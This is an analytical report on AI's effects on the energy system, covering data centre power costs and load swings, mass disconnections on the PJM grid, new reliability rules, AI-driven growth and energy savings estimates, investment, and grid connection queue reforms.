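The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt to build, including its computers. At a load factor of 70%, each kilowatt of capacity uses about 6.1 MWh a year. Between February and October, the rise in European gas prices added about $120/MWh to the fuel cost of an efficient gas plant. If a data centre had to pay the full increase, its electricity would cost about $740 more per kilowatt a year, less than 2% of the construction cost. The same increase would be much harder for a steelworks or a poor household to bear. In a shortage,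 data centres can therefore afford to keep buying electricity at prices that force other customers to cut back.

### Sudden swings in load

The chips in an AI cluster all calculate at the same time, then exchange results, which takes less power, and then calculate again. The site's load can therefore rise and fall very quickly. The IEA cites one case, from Elevate Energy Consulting, in which the load of part of a data centre used for AI training rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. The agency also reports that the load of AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half their capacity within a second.

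No gas turbine can keep up with this. A typical fast turbine that is already running can raise its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a single 30 MW turbine would need 96 seconds to go from 6 to 30 MW. A battery would have to cover the shortfall until then, which comes to ½ × 24 MW × 96 seconds, or about 0.32 MWh. The battery therefore needs high power output but little storage capacity.

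For a site connected to the grid, 24 MW is tiny compared with PJM's expected peak of 166 GW, but rapid swings can cause local problems. They can make the voltage unstable on nearby lines and distort the alternating current that other customers receive, especially where data centres cluster.

Operators can smooth the shortest swings in load with capacitors and longer ones with batteries. They can also run useless calculations on their chips so that the load falls less, but this wastes electricity. The IEA expects data centres' battery storage, excluding short-term backup systems, to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to 20–25 GW in 2030. Unless new factories open elsewhere, most of these batteries will come from China, so using them to make the grid more reliable will make supply chains slightly less secure.

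### Data centres that disconnect together

The disturbance on 22 July began in northern Virginia at about 7:55 a.m. McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, that sensors recorded its effects on voltage as far away as Chicago. PJM (2026) later explained that the data centres had switched to their own generators, and that this was the largest such event in its history. The 3.9 GW they had been drawing was nearly 40% of the roughly 10 GW that PJM supplies to large computing sites.

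Losing demand can be as dangerous as losing a power plant, because generation has to match demand at every moment. When a large load disappears, generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises, because the lines are carrying much less power. If either rises too far, power plants may disconnect to protect their equipment, which can leave the grid short of electricity.

Operators managed the imbalance in July without lasting harm to the grid, but PJM (2026) reported in September that its head of system operations, David Souder, called this way of operating "unsustainable".

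An earlier event shows how a small fault can have such a large effect. Dominion, the local utility, described it in slides for the *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the grid standards body. On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester, a device that protects equipment from high voltage, failed on a transmission line. Automatic switches cut the line off, then reconnected it five times in case the fault had cleared, as it can when the cause is a fallen branch. The fault was still there, and the voltage nearby dipped again with each attempt.

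Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power. Voltage on the transmission network rose by 10 kilovolts, and within seven minutes operators had disconnected nine banks of capacitors, which normally help keep voltage up. All the protective equipment on Dominion's lines worked as designed.

The data centres' equipment also worked as its owners intended. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the grid and the servers and switches to batteries when the voltage falls too far. According to slides from the manufacturer Schneider Electric at the NERC conference, its traditional models start gradually returning to grid power after one second of stable voltage. Other sites stay off the grid much longer. In the first two Virginia events, the load took more than three hours to return, while in later ones most of it came back within about 15 minutes.

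These disconnections are probably avoidable. Dominion found that some data centres kept all their load on the grid, however near they were to the fault. Customers with similar voltage dips reacted differently, and so did sites owned by the same company. Equipment design and settings therefore seem to matter a great deal. Schneider presented new UPS software that keeps drawing some grid power during a moderate dip and returns to 90% of the previous load within 0.3 seconds of the voltage recovering. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but utilities can check it with meters at each site.

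It is harder to tell how often such events will happen. Dominion reports several events of 500–1,700 MW each since July 2024, but PJM counts only three in two years, including the one in July 2026. PJM may be leaving out smaller ones. Most of the events ERCOT has recorded in Texas since 2023 involved only cryptocurrency mines, and the rest involved industrial or oil and gas sites, so most of the direct evidence about data centres comes from Virginia.

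Past events are also a poor guide because the load is growing quickly. PJM expects to add up to 30 GW of large computing sites by 2030. If nearly 40% of the resulting total disconnected at once, the loss would be about 16 GW. This is an extreme case because a single fault does not lower the voltage equally across PJM's region, but even a much smaller loss could exceed the one in July.

Planners' studies had not predicted any of the many losses of computing load that NERC has analysed since 2022, according to a draft NERC alert (2026). Utilities have long experience with factories, whose motors respond to voltage dips in familiar ways, but much less with sites full of electronics that can all switch to batteries within a fraction of a second.

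### New rules for staying connected

NERC first recommended better practices to grid companies in September 2025. Their replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures for computational loads, so on 4 May 2026 NERC issued a more serious alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026). The alert lists seven actions, such as collecting data on each site's equipment, simulating the loss of many sites at once and installing devices that record how each site responds to a fault. Grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but there is no penalty for ignoring the actions.

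In July, FERC ordered NERC to propose mandatory reliability standards for computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the proposed standards had passed their final industry ballot. They would cover sites of at least 50 MW that connect to the grid at 100 kV or more.

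The voltage threshold could matter as much as the size threshold. According to Dominion's slides, customers covered by the utility's own rules for loads above 50 MW still connect to the lower-voltage distribution network. Depending on how NERC defines the connection point, its standards could leave out some of the sites that caused the problem in Virginia.

*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM wants its rules to take effect on 16 January 2027. New computing sites of at least 50 MW would have to show that they can stay connected through ordinary disturbances before joining the grid, and existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM argues that July's event would have had smaller effects if data centres had followed these rules.

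It is important that rules cover existing data centres, because those were the ones that disconnected. ERCOT's February proposal exempts data centres already in operation and many under development. This spares owners the cost of changing their equipment, but leaves the grid exposed to further disconnections while the old equipment is in use.

Dominion updates its own connection requirements every six months and does not have to wait for industry-wide agreement. It now requires customers to stay connected through six voltage dips of 50–70 milliseconds each, enough for an initial fault and five attempts to reconnect the line. It has installed meters at 51 data centres because it could not tell from substation measurements which sites had switched.

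### AI tools for the grid

Companies also use AI to make the electricity supply more reliable. The IEA reports that AI tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers in the United States for signs of impending failure, so that utilities can repair them before customers lose power. The agency's source for this example is C3.ai, a company that sells such software, and the claim of a significant reduction in outages has no figure to support it. A convincing test would compare failures of monitored transformers with those of similar transformers not monitored with AI.

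In another of the agency's examples, software controls more than 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries. When power is scarce, it can automatically cut their electricity use by up to 2 GW in total. That is about 1.3 kW per device, which is plausible. The figures come from an earlier IEA publication, not directly from a vendor. The actual reduction may be smaller on a cold evening, when residents want their heating on.

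Better forecasts can also help operators prepare for changes in wind and solar power. In Chile, an AI model that is up to 15% more accurate than earlier methods has reduced how much wind power operators have to turn away. The 15% figure appears to be the best result, so the average may be lower.

Most successes with AI in the energy sector so far are individual projects. In an IEA survey of energy companies, the most common obstacle was a lack of digital skills, followed by limited knowledge of what AI can do and concerns about data protection. Regulation can also discourage utilities from using AI. Many utilities earn an approved return on what they invest in equipment, so they may profit more from a new power line than from software that lets an old one carry more electricity.

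### Cyberattacks

The IEA warns that AI could make cyberattacks on energy systems easier and more powerful, while the growing number of connected devices gives attackers more ways in. It does not estimate the size of this risk. AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws in 2026, which makes the concern more pressing. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but flaws in grid equipment may take a long time to fix because operators cannot easily shut the equipment down for an update.

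Software that helps the grid can also make it more vulnerable to attack. If attackers took control of the software that manages 1.5 million European heating and cooling devices, they could switch all the devices off and on together. A sudden change of 2 GW would be about half the size of July's event in Virginia, and attackers could repeat it or time it for when the grid was already strained. Software that only monitors transformers is safer in this respect, although false readings could still lead a utility to disconnect healthy equipment or leave a failing transformer in service.

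## The wider economy: growth models, investment and energy savings

AI could affect energy demand far beyond data centres. If it makes workers more productive, people will earn more and spend some of the money on things that take energy to make or use. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 0.9–2.6%. At the top of that range, the extra demand would be about three times the electricity that data centres use in the agency's highest case. AI tools could also save energy in factories, vehicles and buildings, possibly more than data centres consume. Both estimates are much less certain than the projections for data centres, because they depend on how widely companies adopt AI and how much they gain from it.

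### From office tasks to world energy demand

The growth figures come from economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, and a colleague at Harvard. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, calculate each sector's productivity gain over ten years as

task gain × exposure × rise in adoption

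The task gain is how much more productive AI makes people on tasks it can help with. The economists use 30%, an average of the three most precise experimental estimates. Exposure is the share of a sector's tasks that AI can speed up substantially. Adoption is the share of firms that use AI intensively in their core business, which averaged about 4% across OECD countries in 2024.

If half of a country's tasks are exposed and adoption rises from 5% to 40% of firms, productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.35, or about 5%. Higher productivity usually attracts more investment, so the economists multiply the gain by 1.5, to about 8% over the decade, or nearly 0.8 percentage points a year.

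Filippucci and colleagues expect AI adoption to follow an S-shaped curve, like that of electricity, computers and mobile phones. They project that adoption will reach 30–60% by 2034 in leading countries such as the United States and South Korea, but only 2–10% in Mexico and Colombia.

The sector gains then feed into a model of trade among 76 countries. When AI makes an industry more productive, its prices fall, which benefits customers at home and abroad but hurts foreign competitors that have not adopted AI. In the central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the country.

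The IEA ran its energy models for each major economy using the higher GDP. The table shows the results for 2035, relative to a baseline without the AI boost.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | +1.3% | +3.8% |
| World energy demand | +0.9% | +2.6% |
| Extra energy, in exajoules (EJ) | 6 | 19 |
| Energy increase divided by GDP increase | 0.69 | 0.68 |

An exajoule is about 278 TWh. The low case adds roughly as much energy as the United Kingdom uses in a year, and the high case as much as Japan uses. The 1–4% quoted earlier, from the summary of the IEA's report, is probably a mistake, because it matches the GDP range rounded to whole numbers. The chapter's 0.9–2.6% is the better figure.

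Even that range may be too high if the baseline already includes some of AI's benefits. Filippucci and colleagues warn against simply adding their gains to existing growth forecasts, which usually assume continued technological progress. The IEA acknowledges that AI's gains are hard to separate from that progress. If half of the AI gain were already in the baseline, the additional energy demand would be about 0.5–1.3%.

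The results for emerging economies depend heavily on China and India, which account for most of those economies' extra GDP. Filippucci and colleagues have no comparable official data on AI use in either country. Using a statistical model, they estimate that just 0.04% of Indian firms currently use AI intensively, while informal surveys suggest that the share is higher than in the United States, which would put it at about 9%. They mostly use the higher figure. With the lower one, India would gain very little from its own use of AI.

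The OECD model also does not include the possibility that electricity shortages slow the spread of AI, and the IEA describes no step in which higher energy demand raises prices and reduces growth. Both effects could matter because turbines, transformers and grid connections are all in short supply.

### Why energy demand grows less than GDP

The last row of the table shows an elasticity, the percentage change in energy demand for each 1% change in GDP. An elasticity of about 0.7 means that a 1% larger economy uses about 0.7% more energy.

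Part of the reason is where the growth happens. AI helps most with office work, so the largest gains go to rich countries with big finance, computing and professional services sectors. These countries use less energy per dollar of output. Suppose rich countries produce 60% of world GDP and use 35% of its energy, and AI raises their GDP by 5% and everyone else's by 2%. World GDP would then rise by 3.8%. Even if energy demand grew in line with GDP in every country, world demand would rise by only about 3%, an elasticity of 0.8.

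Energy demand also tends to grow more slowly than GDP within rich countries. A consultancy that does more work with AI needs little extra energy in its offices, and a household that already has a heated home and two cars may spend a pay rise on things that use little energy. Since the mid-2000s, energy use per person in advanced economies has fallen by 15% while GDP per person has risen by a quarter. In the high case, AI-driven growth is just enough to stop total energy demand in advanced economies from falling. In emerging economies, demand would rise by 16% by 2035, rather than the 13% otherwise expected.

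World energy demand has grown by 1.9% a year since 2000 and GDP by 3.3%, a ratio of about 0.6. But this ratio includes efficiency improvements that would have happened even with slower growth. The 0.7 ratio compares two versions of the same year, so a somewhat higher value is reasonable.

It could be higher still if AI transforms manufacturing. Filippucci and colleagues leave out robots because they consider the near-term effects too uncertain. Robots that made steel, cars and houses cheaper would shift growth towards goods that take much more energy to produce than services such as legal advice.

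The GDP forecast is nevertheless the larger source of uncertainty. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, which would raise energy use by about 5% at an elasticity of 0.7. eTrade for all, a partnership led by the UN's trade agency, reports a projection of 12–13% more GDP by 2040, which would raise energy use by roughly 8–9% at the same elasticity.

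That projection includes AI's savings on cross-border trade costs, which the OECD model leaves out. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), at the World Trade Organization, also include these savings and vary the extent to which less-prepared economies catch up. Catch-up would matter for energy because energy demand in poorer countries responds more strongly to growth.

### Do workers really gain 30%?

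Every later result depends on the task gain. If it were 15% instead of 30%, the productivity gains would halve, and the extra energy demand would fall by about half.

The IEA describes the evidence from experiments as consistent and lists six studies as showing that AI made workers faster or more productive, but one of them found the opposite. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The IEA's table reports that they completed tasks 19% faster.

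This mistake does not affect the GDP estimates, because the study is not among the experiments that Filippucci and colleagues cite. But it obscures a reason to doubt their 30% figure. Many of the favourable experiments gave people standard tasks, whereas Becker and colleagues studied 16 experienced developers working on their own mature projects. AI may help people less when they already know their work very well.

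Newer AI tools have probably reversed the slowdown. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, again deciding at random whether developers could use AI for each task.

| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
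| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall and 25% for the developer who gained most. If 6% were typical of all exposed work, the OECD model's gains would shrink to a fifth of their size, and AI would add only about 0.2–0.5% to energy demand in 2035.

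The true effect is probably larger. By late 2025, many developers refused to take part because they disliked working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without it. The experiment therefore missed much of the work for which AI was most useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI. METR calls the results very weak evidence of how much faster AI makes developers.

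Workers report much larger gains. In a survey published by METR (2026) in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4-fold to 2-fold, depending on the question. Value matters more than speed for GDP, because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Even a 1.4-fold increase, or 40%, would exceed the OECD's 30%. But METR's staff, who know how unreliable such estimates have been, reported the smallest gains of any group.

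Faster work by individuals may also create more work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers still gained from AI in 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A company benefits little from faster coding if colleagues then spend longer checking and repairing the code.

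Other assumptions in the OECD model may be too cautious. Its exposure figures rest on what language models could do in 2023, with or without additional software. Models can now complete long tasks that they would have failed at then, so AI can probably help with many more tasks. Businesses' use of AI also grew by about 50% between 2024 and 2025 in both the European Union and the United States. Filippucci and colleagues say this growth would lead to about 60% adoption in ten years if it continued along the usual curve, which is their fast scenario. A task gain below 30% could therefore still produce a GDP increase within the published range.

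National statistics do not yet show whether AI is raising productivity. US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, one of the strongest results in two decades, but quarterly figures are volatile and the IEA considers the causes uncertain.

### Energy that AI could save

The IEA estimates that existing AI tools could save 13.5 EJ a year by 2035 if companies and households used them widely. That is about as much energy as Indonesia uses in a year, or 3% of global final energy consumption. Industry would account for about 8 EJ of the savings, and transport and buildings for most of the rest.

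These savings come from many small improvements. At a Brazilian steelmaker, for example, an AI tool uses data from blast furnaces to predict their temperature, which helps operators use less fuel and raw material for each tonne of iron. Other tools adjust heating in buildings or find shorter routes for lorries.

The agency starts with documented cases like these and scales the savings up to whole sectors. This method probably exaggerates what a typical company would save, because companies are more likely to publicise successes and to try AI first where they already have good data. For example, a tool might save 5% of the energy at a modern steelworks, but if only half of the industry has the necessary sensors, and the average saving in that half is 3%, the industry as a whole saves 1.5%. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out tools that do not exist yet.

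AI could also make energy-intensive industries more competitive. The IEA says in one place that existing tools can cut these industries' energy costs by 3–10 percentage points and in another by 3–10%. If energy makes up 30% of the cost of producing a tonne of metal, a 10% cut in the energy bill lowers the total cost by 3%, while a cut of 10 percentage points could mean that the total cost falls by 10%. The IEA almost certainly means the smaller effect, because its chart shows percentage reductions in energy costs alongside energy's share of production costs. A 3% saving would still be valuable to a steelmaker with a profit margin of 5%.

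The rebound effect may reduce the saving, because a more efficient service becomes cheaper and people use more of it. If better routing means lorries burn 10% less fuel per tonne delivered, haulage becomes cheaper and customers may order 3% more of it. Total fuel use then falls to 0.90 × 1.03 = 92.7% of its original level, a saving of 7.3% instead of 10%. Haulage would have to grow by more than 11% for total fuel use to rise. That is unlikely for an established service like freight, but possible for a new one such as self-driving taxis.

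### Barriers to using AI

In the IEA's 2025 survey, far more energy companies named a lack of digital skills among their staff as their greatest barrier than named an inability to hire AI specialists. This suggests that many would rather train the people they have. Consultants can help, but they often know little about energy markets and regulation.

The survey is weaker evidence about the 13.5 EJ saving, because most of it would have to come from factories, vehicles and buildings that energy companies do not run. A haulage firm or a cement maker may face different obstacles. The survey also cannot show how much more energy companies would use AI if they had the skills.

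Missing data could be just as hard to overcome, because an AI tool cannot adjust a building's energy use well if nobody measures it more than a few times a year. Only 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, and for gas the share is 10–15%.

### Why the effects cannot be added together

The IEA declines to calculate AI's net effect on energy by subtracting the savings from the extra demand, because the estimates differ so much in scope and reliability.

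| Effect in 2035 | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 700–1,700 TWh, or 2.5–6.1 EJ | Server shipments and tracking of building projects |
| Extra demand from AI-driven growth | 6–19 EJ | GDP model combined with energy models |
| Savings from AI tools | Up to 13.5 EJ | Case studies scaled up to whole sectors |

Simple addition would give a range from a net saving of about 5 EJ, if demand is low and all the savings are achieved, to a net increase of about 25 EJ, if demand is high and none are. It would then be uncertain whether AI raises or lowers energy use.

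The result would also be misleading, because the estimates overlap and measure different things. A tool that helps a steelworks burn less coal also makes it more productive, so the same improvement could count both as a saving and as a source of growth. The data centre figure includes ordinary cloud computing and storage as well as AI. The savings are in energy delivered to final users, whereas the growth estimate seems to include energy lost in power plants. That estimate implies a world total of about 700 EJ, compared with final consumption of about 450 EJ today.

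The scenarios in the World Energy Outlook include only data centre demand. This is sensible, but leaving out the effects of AI-driven growth and energy savings amounts to assuming that they are zero or cancel out. The demand projections could therefore be too low if AI greatly increases growth, or too high if companies save energy on the scale the agency considers possible.

### Investment in data centres

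The central projection for data centres implies investment of $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion a year. About 20% of this is for energy, including power plants, grids and backup equipment. The rest is mainly for computers and buildings. The energy investment would be about 4% of the $18 trillion that the IEA expects the whole energy sector to invest over the same period.

Spending is already close to this level. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA reported in April 2026 that they were set to spend 75% more in 2026. For a slightly wider group of companies, the agency put the 2026 total at $715 billion, based on company plans and analysts' estimates. That is more than the entire US energy sector invested in 2024. If these companies kept spending $715 billion a year, they alone would invest almost $3.6 trillion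 from 2026 to 2030. The projection therefore does not require their spending to keep growing as it did in 2025 and 2026.

The spending planned for 2026 depends on investors staying confident, because it would absorb almost all the cash that the largest companies generate from their operations, and AI companies had already borrowed about $200 billion in 2025. Building and equipping an advanced AI data centre, excluding staff and electricity, costs about four times the annual revenue that Michael Thomas estimates it can earn. A fall in the price of AI services could make many planned sites unprofitable.

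Investors became more cautious in late 2025. The market value of "neo-clouds", newer companies that rent out computing power for AI, rose by 110% between March and October, but almost all of that gain was gone by February 2026. The value of the largest technology companies stopped growing over the same months.

### What share prices show about energy companies

Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so they can show which energy businesses investors associate with AI. The IEA compared daily price movements before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In simplified form, its regression is

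energy return = a + b × AI return + d × AI return × after launch + controls

where "after launch" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. The coefficient d measures how much more closely the energy shares have followed AI shares since the launch. If d is 0.5, a 1% rise in AI shares now comes with a return on energy shares that is half a percentage point higher than it would have been before. The controls include major changes in US energy policy.

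The link became markedly stronger for makers of large gas turbines and grid equipment and for US nuclear companies. The change was not statistically significant for most other parts of the energy sector, including US utilities, even those in states with many data centres.

Regulation may explain the result for utilities, since many of them earn a return that regulators approve, whereas a turbine maker with a full order book can raise its prices. From December 2022 to January 2026, the market value of utilities in data centre hotspots rose by 38%, compared with 17% for other US utilities and more than 70% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors may expect data centres to help utilities somewhat, even though the regression found no clear link in daily prices.

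The regression cannot show that data centres caused the change. Turbine makers also benefit from new factories and electric heating, and investors may trade their shares together with AI shares because both are fashionable. Share prices also reveal little about electricity bills, because a utility's shares could rise whether it is data centres or households that pay it well.

### If demand falls short

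The IEA expects data centres to require between $0.5 trillion and $1 trillion of energy investment by 2030, depending on how quickly they grow. If energy companies prepare for rapid growth and demand turns out to be low, they could overspend by up to $500 billion and be left with stranded assets, which stop earning money before their owners have recovered the cost.

The actual losses would probably be much smaller. Companies would cancel some projects once they saw demand weakening. Data centres also account for only about a tenth of the expected growth in world electricity demand, so other customers could use many of the new plants. But a substation or power line built for one data-centre cluster would be much harder to reuse. Large-load tariffs move some of this risk from utilities to developers.

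Turbine manufacturers are also expanding cautiously. Siemens Energy plans to raise its annual turbine capacity from 17 GW in 2024 to as much as 30 GW by 2028–30 without enlarging its factories, and GE Vernova is expanding within existing sites. This caution will leave them with fewer idle factories to pay for if orders collapse, but it will keep turbines scarce if demand stays high.

Nuclear start-ups are more vulnerable. Technology companies have signed firm contracts, some lasting up to 25 years, for 7.1 GW from existing nuclear plants. Their agreements for small modular reactors, a new type that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, cover 45 GW, but most are less formal and lack firm financing. Developers expect the first of these reactors to open around 2030. If AI companies withdrew before then, few finished reactors would be left without buyers for their power, but the start-ups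 could lose the customers they need to build any.

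## Calls for cooperation between governments, energy companies and technology firms

Energy companies risk building too little or too much for data centres partly because they don't know which projects will go ahead. In Texas, large customers had asked to connect more than 230 GW by January 2026, nearly three times the state's record demand. Most of these projects will probably never open, but the grid operator cannot easily tell which ones. The IEA wants governments, grid operators and technology companies to share more of what they know, and in April 2026 it promised to hold a regular forum for them. Local opposition has also become an obstacle, and better planning alone may not remove it.

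### What the IEA asks of each group

The IEA proposes three principles. Governments and utilities should manage data centre applications actively and invest in power supply ahead of need. Grid operators should reward customers that can be flexible. Governments should also remove barriers that keep energy companies from using AI. The table sorts the main requests by who would have to act.

| Group | What the IEA wants it to do |
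|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | Reform connection queues, speed up permits, divide costs fairly, and set rules on energy data and cybersecurity |
| Grid operators and utilities | Forecast demand together with developers, and offer faster connections to sites that can cut their load |
| Technology companies and developers | Disclose electricity use and expected load growth, and use batteries, generators and computing jobs to help the grid |
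| Energy companies | Digitalise equipment, make data easier to share and train staff |

The first two principles are about supplying power to data centres, while the third is mainly about how the energy sector could benefit from AI. They overlap where software lets existing lines carry more electricity. Wide use of existing AI tools could free 175 GW of transmission capacity and save the electricity sector up to $110 billion a year, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the IEA's overview of its work on AI. Data centres are expected to draw about 108 GW on average in 2030, but much of the freed capacity could be on lines far from them.

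Energy companies need data to use these tools, and policies that open up electricity data cover only 10% of the world's consumption. Grid operators' legal duties to protect their control systems also limit what they can share. Their caution is understandable, since cyberattacks on energy utilities tripled in four years. But a utility can release past demand data to train a forecasting model without exposing its control systems, so openness and security conflict less than they might seem. The European Union already requires smart metering and gives customers free access to their consumption data in a standard form.

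Regulation is less effective at supplying staff with AI skills. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of AI professionals in utilities, mining, oil and gas was on average 40% lower than in sectors such as finance, education and technology.

### Why developers apply for more than they need

A developer can build a data centre in one to two years, but in many places may wait five to ten years for a grid connection. A utility that waits until construction starts to order equipment will be years late, but if it orders earlier, it risks preparing for a project that never opens.

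Data centre developers and grid operators each have information that would help the other. Developers know how many places they have applied to for a grid connection, how quickly they expect to install servers and which computing jobs could wait. Grid operators know where there is spare capacity and what an upgrade would cost. If operators don't publish this, applying may be a developer's only way to find out.

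Suppose a developer wants to build one 1 GW data centre, and each application has an independent 30% chance of leading to a timely connection. Filing five applications raises the chance of at least one timely connection to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If ten developers do the same, the queue contains 50 GW of requests for at most 10 GW of data centres. Engineers have to study all 50 GW, which slows every application and gives developers a reason to file even more.

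A fee can discourage this. The nth application raises the chance of getting at least one connection by p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the chance that a single application succeeds. It is worth making if

p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × V > c

where V is the value of a timely connection and c is the non-refundable cost of applying. If V is $100 million, the third application is worth $14.7 million and the fourth $10.3 million. A fee of $12 million would therefore limit each developer to three applications and shrink the queue from 50 to 30 GW.

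However, a 1 GW AI data centre may bring in more than $10 billion a year, so a timely connection could easily be worth $1 billion. The fee would then have to exceed $100 million to have the same effect. A smaller fee would mostly deter companies with less money, including some with serious plans.

### The connection queue in Texas

ERCOT's queue of large loads held about 63 GW in December 2024, roughly three-quarters of it for data centres. The queue grew to 130 GW by April 2025 and to over 230 GW by January 2026. Texas's record peak demand is 85 GW.

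The queue is unrealistically large compared with the supply of computer equipment. If three-quarters of the January total was still for data centres, they had requested about 170 GW. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the world's production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Filling the Texas sites with these servers would take the world's entire output for roughly six or seven years, even after allowing for the power used for cooling. Some sites would hold ordinary servers, which need less of this memory, but too few to make the total plausible.

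The Texas grid also has a long queue of proposed power plants. In January 2026 it included 225 GW of wind and solar and 57 GW of gas, twice as much gas as in April 2025. Batteries were the largest single technology. The IEA points out that applications for plants and for large loads put pressure on the same regulatory system. An application for a speculative data centre can therefore delay a real power plant, including one that would help supply other data centres.

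### Reforms to the queue and their results

Under a first-come, first-served rule, an early applicant can hold 300 MW of capacity at a substation without owning any land, while a developer with land, permits and financing waits behind it. A "first ready, first connected" rule lets the prepared developer connect first. Some grid operators also give priority to projects that avoid congested parts of the network. Others have set firmer deadlines for their own studies, sometimes with penalties for missing them.

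"Use it or lose it" rules apply after a customer has reserved capacity. A site that has reserved 1 GW but never drawn more than 500 MW might have to give up part of the remainder, so that another customer could connect without new lines. At the metered Texas sites, the highest loads levelled off at 40–50% of the authorised connections, which suggests that such rules could free a lot of capacity. The rules need generous deadlines because operators fill data centres gradually. A badly designed rule could lead an operator to waste electricity just to keep its reservation.

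BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study of 17 markets commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, concludes that most of these reforms are too new to show whether they speed up connections. It finds minimal evidence for rules that require projects to reach a certain stage before they can apply, and no evidence yet of a benefit from Batch Zero, the Texas process for studying many projects together instead of one by one.

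Financial commitments have the best results. The large-load tariff at Ohio Power (AEP Ohio) cut requested demand from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. This is a large drop, but it doesn't show how much sooner the remaining projects will get power. Some of the dropped requests were probably duplicates. Other developers may have moved to a different state or chosen onsite gas plants, which Ohio approves quickly.

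The same proportional cut in Texas would still leave about 100 GW in the queue, more than the state's record peak demand, so deposits can make a forecast much more accurate and still leave it too unreliable to guide construction.

### Choosing which data centres to connect

Where capacity is very scarce, governments and grid operators also have to choose between serious projects. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and later invited applications for 200 MW. Applicants must meet national strategic objectives, according to BloombergNEF. Spain ranks applications by sustainability, while German grid operators give more weight to how far a project has advanced.

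None of these three countries selects by price, although the French utility EDF considers price when it offers sites to developers. Bidding would discourage duplicate applications and show how much each company values a connection. But AI companies could outbid nearly all factories and housing developments competing for the same capacity, so a government may have good reasons to set some aside.

Ireland sets conditions for new large loads instead of holding a contest. These loads increasingly have to come with their own generation, and developers must match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. A data centre with a constant load of 100 MW would need about 700 GWh of new renewable supply a year. This would take about 270 MW of wind capacity, if the wind farms produced 30% of their maximum output on average. Because the match is annual, the site can still depend on gas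 whenever the wind is weak. BloombergNEF expects the Irish rules to encourage investment in gas plants as well as renewables.

The IEA supports temporary caps in highly constrained areas, but prefers to use incentives and faster permits to steer developers to places with spare capacity. Singapore's cap protected its own grid but may have saved little electricity across the region. Some of the demand it turned away may have moved to neighbouring Malaysia, which has become a main source of growth in South-East Asia's pipeline of more than 6 GW.

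### What technology companies disclose

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta used about 110 TWh of electricity in their data centres in 2024, 20% more than the year before. That was only about a quarter of the world total for data centres, and the figure is partly an estimate because the IEA had to work out Amazon's electricity use from its water demand. The IEA had no company data for 2025 when it published its report in April 2026.

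Better annual totals would improve global estimates, but a local utility also needs to know when a new data center in its area will fill up. The IEA therefore also asks for information on how quickly each site's load will grow. Developers have commercial reasons to keep this secret, since it could help rivals estimate their future computing capacity. Reporting it confidentially to the grid operator would avoid most of that problem, as long as operators could compare reports to find duplicates.

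Disclosure will not settle every disagreement about demand. BloombergNEF expects data centres to use 2,354 TWh in 2035, well above the 1,700 TWh in the IEA's highest case. Part of the gap may come from different estimates of current use, which companies could help to correct, but most of it must come from different expectations about how AI will develop, which the companies don't know either.

### The promised forum

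Fatih Birol announced on 16 April 2026 that the IEA would "soon launch a new platform for government and industry" to discuss energy and AI regularly. The announcement gave no starting date, list of members or programme. In early December, the agency still promised continued dialogue in its overview of its AI work but did not mention the platform. The platform may have begun without publicity, but it has no known members or results.

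The IEA had already taken some steps toward such cooperation. Its work plan for 2025–26 included regular meetings where governments and companies would point out new risks and comment on the agency's analysis. In 2025, the agency also held a series of such meetings with Canada, which then chaired the G7 group of rich democracies, to help prepare a G7 work plan on energy and AI. An IEA conference in December 2024 drew more than 500 people.

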